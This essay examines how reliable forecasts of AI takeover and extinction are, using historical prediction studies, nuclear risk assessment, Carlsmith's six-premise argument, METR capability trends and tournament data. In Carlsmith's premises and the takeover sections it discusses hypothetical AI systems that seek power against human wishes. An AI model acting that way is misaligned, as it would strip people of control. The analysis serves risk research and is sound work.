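Luu thinks this scoring is too lenient, because he counts near misses as misses. Counting all 69 doubtful predictions as misses would only lower the overall rate from 44% to 37%. His objection to the wording of the predictions is more serious. The scorers marked as correct a statement that something "may well" happen and a passage that was mostly a series of questions about computers in sport. Luu would have excluded both as unfalsifiable, but he accepts that the three writers did much better than the futurists in his own review.

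A different scorer might also judge the same statements differently. In early 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used an AI model to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model and the original scorers agreed on seven of the ten predictions they had in common.

Karnofsky concludes that if casual guesses by novelists came true nearly half the time, people should take careful forecasts about AI seriously. He points out that today's forecasters have spent thousands of hours on the question, trained themselves in calibration and stated probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if it rests on a guessed number. The novelists gave no probabilities and did little research, so their success rate does not show how much either would improve a forecast.

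### Why these records teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from such studies how much Open Philanthropy could rely on its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that he could learn little from the studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". That could mean a computer that beats the world chess champion, one that passes an IQ test, or one that can do any intellectual job. Another was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout those years and long afterward, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. In Mullins's study, checking 41% of the forecasts took at least a moderate amount of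 interpretation.

A precise forecast may also be impossible to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that exact year.

Researchers rarely have a baseline for the forecasts they can check. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 which of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations they expected, so it is unclear whether a 45% success rate was better or worse than those people would have achieved. Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Forecasters weren't randomly assigned to methods either, so a method may look good only because its users were better forecasters or had easier questions.

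Muehlhauser's remaining objections matter most for the professor. Hardly any of the old forecasters said how confident they were, and it is hard to know whether their questions and methods were similar enough to today's. He wrote before Tetlock's 25-year results appeared, which avoid several of these problems but do not cover new technology.

### One prediction in four classes

If a witness testifies without qualification that AI will take over by 2050, a lawyer could place this prediction in at least four classes of past predictions, each with a different record of accuracy.

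| Class | Record | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts about computing | Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for computing and communications, scored by Albright | About 80% |
| Forecasts of a technology's social effects | The three novelists' predictions about economic and cultural effects, from Karnofsky | 35% |
| Forecasts of catastrophe | No systematic study; Luu's informal look at well-known pessimists | Close to zero |
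| Forecasts more than 20 years ahead | Mullins's study, all subjects | 36% |

The witness would prefer to cite the first row and the opposing lawyer the third, and both would be quoting accurately. Choosing a class by subject does not settle which number to use, because Luu's 7% for Kurzweil also comes largely from predictions about computing, and Kott and Perconti's 76% comes from forecasts more than 20 years ahead. The class that fits best, forecasts that a computing technology would cause a catastrophe more than 20 years later, contains no forecasts that have been scored.

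The record of catastrophe predictions is the weakest of the four. Luu's main example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later extended this to include the 1980s. Luu found that other pessimists whose predictions were specific enough to judge also tended to predict collapses that did not happen, but he looked only quickly. Forecasts of extinction have a hit rate of zero however great the danger was, because only survivors can score them. A predicted catastrophe can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning.

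The choice between the first two rows has a better basis. A takeover is something AI would do to the world, so the witness should not use Kahn and Wiener's 80% accuracy rate, which comes from predictions of what computers and satellites could do. Wise and the table of novelists both suggest that the effects of technology are harder to predict than the technology itself. In an example from Luu, the futurist Patrick Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but wrongly inferred that people would have many lines at home.

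### From a hit rate to a 10% forecast

The professor said there was a 10% chance that AI will take over, not that it will, and none of the figures in the table can be read as the error rate of that forecast.

Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done badly if the forecasts were 90% confident and well if they were 50% confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If they had given each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would have been 0.45. If they had given each a 45% chance, they would have been perfectly calibrated overall, with a better score of about 0.25. The hit rate is 45% in both cases because it depends only on which innovations they listed.

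A hit rate also does not give the probability of the event. If it did, AI takeover would have a 35% chance just because someone had predicted it as a social effect of technology. Three witnesses could predict three mutually exclusive outcomes, such as takeover, a ban on advanced AI and safe coexistence, and the probabilities would add up to 105%.

A lawyer might try to use the record to correct the forecast instead. Suppose technology forecasters who said 90% were right half the time. They gave odds of nine to one when even odds would have been accurate, so the lawyer divides the professor's odds by nine. His 10% chance of takeover, or one to nine, becomes one to 81, about 1.2%. But the professor also gave a 90% chance of no takeover, which the same correction reduces to 50%, leaving a 50% chance of takeover. The corrected chance of takeover is therefore 1.2% or 50%, depending on which way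 the professor stated the same opinion.

A proper correction would need a calibration record, which the retrospective studies can't supply because most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities.

### Which predictions get counted

Any hit rate also depends on which predictions are counted. Luu observes that most of the futurists he studied made many predictions and later counted only those that came true. Someone who makes 500 predictions with a 4% hit rate can still list 20 successes.

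Suppose writers made 2,000 predictions and 400 came true, a rate of 20%. If admirers quote half of the true predictions and one in 20 of the false ones, a researcher who relies on their quotations will find 200 true predictions and 80 false ones, a rate of 71%. If the quotations instead come from people who enjoy old blunders, and they quote one in 20 of the true predictions and half of the false ones, the researcher will find 20 true and 800 false, a rate of 2.4%. Muehlhauser says that most arguments about long-range forecasting proceed by listing either prescient examples or embarrassing ones.

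Systematic studies reduce this bias by taking every prediction from a fixed set of documents, but they still cannot check them all. Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could verify only 435. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if all the others failed, to about 63%, if they all succeeded. Forecasts about things that never happened may be harder to trace or less likely to have good statistics, so there is no reason to assume that the unverified forecasts resemble the rest.

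Kott and Perconti see a more serious limitation in another omission: they counted predicted technologies that failed to appear, but not technologies that appeared without being predicted. This matters for the colleague who says that AI will stay under control, because that forecast would fail through an event the colleague didn't expect. Wise did compare predictions of change with predictions of no change, and found no significant difference in accuracy. So the colleague can't claim a better record just for predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. However, Wise's predictions concerned technologies and their effects in general, and decades without a disaster are much more common than decades without new inventions.

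## Estimating error from the parts of a forecast

Regulators want to know how likely a nuclear reactor is to have a serious accident before they let it run. Engineers can't measure this by observing repeated meltdowns, so they measure how often valves, pumps and generators fail, and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause one. This gives a probability for an accident nobody has seen. This method is the best precedent for estimating the error in the professor's 10% forecast from the errors in its parts.

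### How engineers estimate the risk of an accident

Engineers call this method probabilistic safety assessment. They draw an event tree, which starts with a mishap such as a power cut and splits at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. To estimate how likely a safety system is to fail, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the broken parts that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, the engineers multiply the probabilities of those failures. If any one of several rare failures would be enough, they add the probabilities.

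Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and then relies on two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one power cut out of 10,000, so an accident happens about once in 100,000 years. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, both fail in about 11 power cuts out of 10,000. An accident is then about 11 times as likely, even though the measured failure rate of one in 100 for each generator is still correct.

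Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared real assessments with the accident record. For light-water reactors, the most common kind, the estimated rate of serious core damage was usually one event per 10,000 to 100,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors had by then run for 10,000 to 15,000 years in total, so even the higher rate implied only about one such event. There had been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately.

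Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few events. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more events in that much operation would be 8% to 19%. If it were one in 100,000, the chance would be at most about one in 2,000. The record is therefore compatible with the higher rate but not with the lower one as an average for all reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was also of a different type, so the comparison is less exact.

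To get more data, Sornette and colleagues used a database of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. They compared the losses with a curve from the best-known early assessment, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government in the 1970s. Events costing over $1 billion had been about 100 times as frequent as the curve implied. In the database, a loss ten times as large was only about one-fifth as frequent. The factor of 100 is rough because the incidents came from many kinds of nuclear facility, but it is too large to be explained by errors in the failure rates of a few valves.

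Sornette and colleagues mostly blame how the assessments combined the parts. Engineers treated common causes of failure crudely, studied one reactor at a time in normal surroundings, and neglected cascades, in which one failure sets off another. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut outside power to several reactors at once, and a tsunami then flooded most of their backup generators. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that Rasmussen's approach generally leaves out events that both start an accident and destroy the protections against it. There are no past data on such catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how far the estimates fall below the true risk.

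*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts go further and think nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant, because every reactor is unique. The same objection applies to one-off forecasts, but engineers can partly answer it because a unique reactor still contains ordinary parts such as pumps. Engineers also no longer treat the total from a risk assessment as the true risk. They use the assessments mainly to find weak points and decide which safety measures are worth the money, which they can do even if the total is wrong.

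### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), written at Open Philanthropy, divides a forecast about AI in a similar way. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

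Carlsmith gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his numbers and what happens if they are all ten percentage points too high or too low.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
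| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power against human wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% (capped) |
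| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

The first five rows describe an AI takeover, and multiplying them gives 5.4%. The last row adds the judgment that a takeover would ruin humanity's future. Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. He made the argument public in April 2021. In a note dated May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't give new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which numbers changed.

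An error of ten points is small for a judgment of this kind, yet if all the errors go in the same direction, the highest total is almost eight times the lowest. Independent errors usually change the total much less. If a coin toss decides whether each premise is ten points too high or too low, 52 of the 64 possible combinations give a total between 2.5% and 8%. Only two, or about 3%, give the extremes in the table.

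A lawyer questioning Carlsmith should look for anything that could push all six of his probabilities the same way. Carlsmith suggests two himself. Most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which could make every premise look more likely to him. He also has a sense that detailed visions of the future like this one generally turn out wrong, which would count against the whole argument.

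Errors shared by every premise can also raise the average overall probability, even when they are as likely to lower each estimate as to raise it. If all six estimates are equally likely to be ten points too high together or ten points too low together, the overall probability averages 7.1%. If the errors are independent, the average stays at about 5%.

Carlsmith tried a wider range for each premise and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His best estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. None of the six numbers comes from a count of past outcomes, the way a valve's failure rate can come from thousands of tests. The 65% for building APS systems comes from forecasts of AI progress and expert opinion. The others come from Carlsmith's own reasoning about incentives, engineering and politics. The ten-point error in the table is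 only an illustration, because nobody has measured how far off such judgments usually are.

### Whether multiplying gives too low an answer

People often object that splitting a forecast into steps makes the event look less likely than it is, partly because forecasters find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

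Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate had been much too low. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was overlooking the connection between the stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and, after surviving it, an 80% chance at each of the others, the estimate would have been 16%. titotal does not reject dividing forecasts into steps, because outsiders do have to get through every stage and most of them fail.

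The number of steps can affect the answer too. Someone reluctant to give any step more than 95% could divide a near certainty into 20 steps and end up with 36%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by condensing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, close to his original answer. But he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make his numbers consistent, so the agreement is weak support for that answer.

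A catastrophe could also happen without all the premises being true. For example, an AI system that lacks one of the three features of an APS system might still seek power. If Carlsmith's six numbers are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. Nuclear engineers had the same problem when they left out some paths to an accident.

Carlsmith replies that some events do need many things to happen, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook them. A fault in one method does not show that another is better. Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides a little evidence on the size of the difference, from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk. Respondents assumed that someone would invent AGI. Their average direct estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 23.2%, while the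 product of their average answers for six steps was 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

Multiplying the parts lowered the answers by about a fifth to a quarter, much less than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The survey can't show which way of asking was more accurate, because nobody knows the true risk.

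### Whether an average misleads

Bates mainly argues that people overestimate the risk because they multiply a single best guess for each step and ignore how uncertain those guesses are. A very low probability at one step brings the product close to zero, and no other step can make up for it, because none can exceed 100%. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a final step at 100% leaves the result unchanged.

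Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%. The headline estimate of 1.6% is the results' geometric mean of odds, calculated by multiplying the odds together and taking a root. This method gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does.

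The ordinary mean of the same simulated risks is about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining different people's answers, and it has done well in tests. But the ordinary mean gives the right probability for betting when someone is unsure which of several levels of risk is the true one, as the professor was with 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If the 5,000 results represent such levels, the probability of catastrophe is 9.6%. Bates's warning is still useful in that case, because a court that heard only "9.6%" would not learn that most of the simulated risks were much lower.

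Drawing the answers independently causes a bigger problem. Suppose one respondent gives each of the six steps a 20% chance, which multiplies to almost zero, and another gives each a 90% chance, which multiplies to 53%. A listener who thinks either could be right might average the two results and get about 27%. But if a computer chooses between their answers separately at each step, the average falls to 2.8%, and a combination with three answers from each respondent gives 0.6%. Most of the computer's combinations mix high and low answers, though neither respondent gave such a mix.

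Bates accepts that this is the strongest argument against the method. The effect on the survey was smaller than in this example. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gives an ordinary mean of about 17.3% instead of 9.6%, and a geometric mean of about 2.3% instead of 1.6%. Bates considers that difference tolerable when estimates vary by a factor of ten or more. But however carefully anyone combines the answers, the results describe what 42 people believe about AI, whereas an engineer who simulates a reactor 5,000 times can start from counted failures.

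### Testing a trend

One way forecasters assess the first of Carlsmith's premises is by extending a trend in what AI can do, and people can measure this method's errors. METR tracks such a trend with a measure called the time horizon.

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures the tasks' difficulty by how long they take people, and a model usually finishes them several times faster. The model's chance of success can differ between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier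 AI Models* explains that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, when the longest time horizon was about an hour. By then, the horizon had been doubling every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Twenty months later, in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

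A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every d months reaches 2^(20/d) hours after 20 months. The table applies this formula to several published doubling times. The two given in days come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 (METR) | 7 hours |
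| 185 days | 2024 (Greenblatt) | 10 hours |
| 135 days | 2025, up to August (Greenblatt) | 23 hours |
| 4 months | 2024 (METR) | 32 hours |

The seven-month trend gave a forecast almost four times too low and would not have reached 27 hours until about December 2027. The four-month trend gave a forecast only about a fifth too high. A forecaster in March 2025 could have defended either one, and METR had called the faster trend only a possibility. Greenblatt's estimate for 2024 is also much slower than METR's, because doubling times calculated over short periods depend heavily on a few models. So the error came largely from the choice of which past period to extend, which the formula doesn't determine.

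Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time developers released the first reasoning models, in 2024. Developers train these models partly by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and programming offers many such problems. Someone who fitted one line to all models since 2019 gave most of the weight to models built before this change.

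The growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues report a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have reached 47 hours in the same 20 months. An earlier post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling time of 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. As of METR's November figure, it had not yet slowed.

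The gap between 27 and 47 hours may come partly from the change of tasks. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR warned that those tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it had to add longer ones. But the best models of March 2025 might not have had a one-hour horizon on the new tasks, so the starting point and the result may be on different scales. AI has improved more than the growth from one hour to 27 suggests if the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones that took people equally long, and less if they are easier.

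Even on a fixed set of tasks, some tenfold increases in time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving at a constant rate.

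The human times contain errors too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changes less because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. If an error of that size affected only the new tasks, the 27 hours could correspond to anything from 12 to 62 hours on the old scale. The seven-month forecast would still be too low, but we could no longer conclude that the four-month forecast was only a fifth too high.

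A later forecast shows how hard it is to score a trend while the measure is changing. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In March, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction. If the old and new tasks are comparable, she may have given up on a good forecast too soon.

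Even a correct forecast of the time horizon would be about software tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that needs more judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the trend with AI companies' internal figures for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of figure do not measure quite the same thing, because a company's everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, and Naam makes the comparison to show that difference.

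The trend is also little evidence about Carlsmith's other premises. If AI progress made it certain that people could build APS systems by 2070, and his other five estimates stayed the same, his total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The remaining uncertainty would come from those five estimates, which nobody has tested.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Engineers who left out a tsunami could have checked every multiplication and still had the wrong answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for mistakes like this. They point out that when a report calculates the probability of a disaster, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of the disaster is

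P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(X | A) is the report's own figure. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possible flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be much more likely to have been flawed than sound.

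This correction usually raises very small probabilities and lowers very high ones, because almost any other estimate would be less extreme. It applies equally to a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of an AI takeover and one who is 99.9% sure of safety. It also applies to an argument that takeover is impossible. If that argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is one in 10,000.

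Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers as a starting point for estimating how often arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, 6.3 of every 100,000 papers had been retracted. Using a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

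Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a mistake in the calculations. If calculation mistakes are independent of the rest, the chance that the argument is sound equals the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculations are correct. Calculation mistakes are the easiest to count. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. For people who assess risks, Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

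Arithmetic errors are the smallest concern in an argument like Carlsmith's, since anyone can check the multiplication in a minute. His model might be inadequate because it leaves out routes to a takeover. Its underlying theory is that capable systems with goals may seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and this might not be true of the AI systems people build. Retractions in biomedicine are poor evidence of how likely either problem is.

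Retraction rates also depend on how often people find mistakes and act on them. Biologists can find mistakes by repeating each other's experiments, but no experiment can yet show that a forecast of AI takeover was wrong. Many arguments about AI appear as essays or online reports, which no journal can retract. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate in about a year and recorded the change in a note, which would not appear in a retraction database. Even the 1% at the top of Ord and colleagues' range looks far too low for such arguments. The early nuclear assessments used measured failure rates and well-understood physics but still badly underestimated the costliest accidents.

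When flaws are more common, the correction can also matter for moderately high risks. Ord and colleagues say it hardly matters for such risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%, and that holds when flaws are rare. But suppose the professor's argument for 10% has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flawed argument is 1%, the formula gives 7.3%, and if it is 20%, the formula gives 13%.

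The professor could reduce the chance that a flaw undermines the forecast by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, there is a 9% chance that both are. But arguments about AI takeover often share assumptions, and the people who make them often read and advise one another, so the chance that both are flawed would be higher than 9%.

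The formula also requires the probability of a takeover if the argument is flawed, which studies of retractions can't provide. In the one-in-a-billion example, Ord and colleagues assumed a figure. For AI takeover, the natural fallback is a base rate, but choosing one raises the dispute over reference classes again.

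## One extinction forecast checked from start to finish

Suppose a witness tells a court that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which was the AI experts' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The opposing witness cites the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The court can apply the same checks to both numbers and, after each check, write down one sentence that the evidence supports.

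### What the experts forecast

Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median estimates from the 29 AI experts who answered were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

The extinction question leaves out much of what people fear from AI. The experts' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12%, four times their median for extinction. Several teams of forecasters argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and one noted that two million people live in the Sahara. Someone who accepts this argument could expect AI to take control of the world and still put the probability of extinction well below 1%.

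The experts were also an unusual group. A reader of Hadshar's post, citing the tournament's report, pointed out that 42% of the experts across all fields had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Everyone stopped revising their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In October 2022, 29 AI experts, who were not chosen at random, gave a median 3% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100.

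### What their record adds

On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear link to their estimates of extinction risk. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which may explain these results. Events in 2025 can't show which of two groups is right about 2100 if both made the same forecasts for 2025.

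Karger and colleagues suspect that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. Or the worried experts may have expected the danger to come late, from AI much stronger than any they would be scored on. Their record fits both explanations, so the court can write only that the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters on short-term questions, which gives little reason to move the 3% up or down.

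### Which past cases fit

The retrospective studies of technology predictions mostly scored claims that something would happen, so their hit rates can't correct a 3% forecast. A base rate for the event itself would be more useful. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected possible reference classes and got chances of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six.

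One reference class is inventions that people might have thought threatening. None has caused extinction, so a simple count gives a rate of zero. Freitas-Groff instead used a formula that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record, so n harmless inventions give a rate of 0.5/(n + 1). For 81 inventions, the rate would be 0.61%. Grouping them into seven broad categories would raise it to about 6%, even though the historical record is the same.

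Another class is species that encountered a much more intelligent species, as large animals did when humans arrived. Freitas-Groff's weighted average for the share that died out is 6.69%, but the geometric mean of the same estimates is 0.524%. For known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, the weighted average is about 0.005%.

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AGI might come to control, with figures ranging from 5% to 60%. These are much higher than the extinction figures, which is another reason not to use the 3% as an estimate of takeover. The sentence for this step is: "Past cases give estimates from 0.01% to 17% for extinction by 2070, and no reference class fits well enough to justify choosing 3%."

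### What the parts add

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to give the chance of extinction by 2100. The experts who answered gave a median of 6%, and their median in the tournament had been 2%. Assuming AI could cause extinction only if AGI arrived by 2070, they seem to have put the chance of that arrival at about one in three. This estimate is rough, because group medians don't have to multiply the way one person's probabilities do.

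Forecasters now expect AGI sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came by then, a 75% chance that it would come by 2065. Together these imply a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. Multiplying that by the 6% gives 3.6%, almost twice the 2% that the same experts gave in 2022.

The two surveys defined AGI differently and questioned different people. The follow-up question also asked about extinction from any cause, so the 6% may include some risk from nuclear war and pandemics. The largest weakness is that the 6% is an opinion about an unprecedented event. The court can write: "If these experts were right about the danger once AGI exists, which nobody has tested, newer forecasts of AGI would raise their estimate from 2% to about 4%."

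### Allowing for a flaw in the reasoning

If there is a 50% chance that the experts' reasoning is sound, and the risk is 1% if it is not, the formula from Ord and colleagues lowers the 3% to 2% (half of 3% plus half of 1%).

The inputs in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often reasoning like the experts' is sound, so 50% and 90% are two values a reasonable person might choose. The values for the risk if the reasoning is unsound are the ends of Freitas-Groff's range, 0.01% and 17%, and a round number between them, 1%.

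| Chance that the reasoning is sound | Risk if it is not | The experts' 3% becomes | The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 2.7% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.8% | 0.44% |
| 90% | 17% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 0.69% |
| 50% | 17% | 10% | 8.7% |

The experts' forecast is between 1.5% and 10%, depending mostly on the risk assigned if the reasoning is unsound. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and one of their examples shows why. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York State, physicists put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than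 the risk it was meant to rule out.

The argument that RHIC was safe did contain a flaw. Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. Finding a flaw in an argument does not show whether its estimate is too high or too low, so a lawyer who exposes one in the experts' reasoning has not shown that 3% is too high.

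### The same checks on 0.38%

The superforecasters answered the same question, so neither 0.38% nor 3% is an estimate of the chance of takeover. There were 88 superforecasters, though some may not deserve the label. One participant wrote online that they believed the organizers had counted them as a superforecaster, and added, "I'm really not." Another remembered a forecaster who gave something a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few careless answers hardly change a median, but a court shouldn't assume that all 88 had a long record of accurate forecasts.

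The superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did, but that doesn't show whether their 0.38% is too low. Freitas-Groff's range includes both their number and the experts'. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction given AGI by 2070 was 1%. Multiplying this by 60% gives 0.6%, compared with the 0.225% that the same respondents had given in the tournament.

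The possibility of a flaw matters more for the lower forecast. In the table, the superforecasters' highest value is about 45 times their lowest, while the experts' highest is about seven times their lowest. When the risk if the reasoning is unsound is 1%, the formula lowers the experts' forecast and raises the superforecasters'. In the bottom row, the two groups' results are nearly equal because most of each comes from the assumed 17%.

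One could instead use each group's number as the fallback for the other. If each forecast has a 50% chance of being sound, both become 1.7%, the average of 3% and 0.38%. Someone who trusts the groups equally could calculate that average without the formula.

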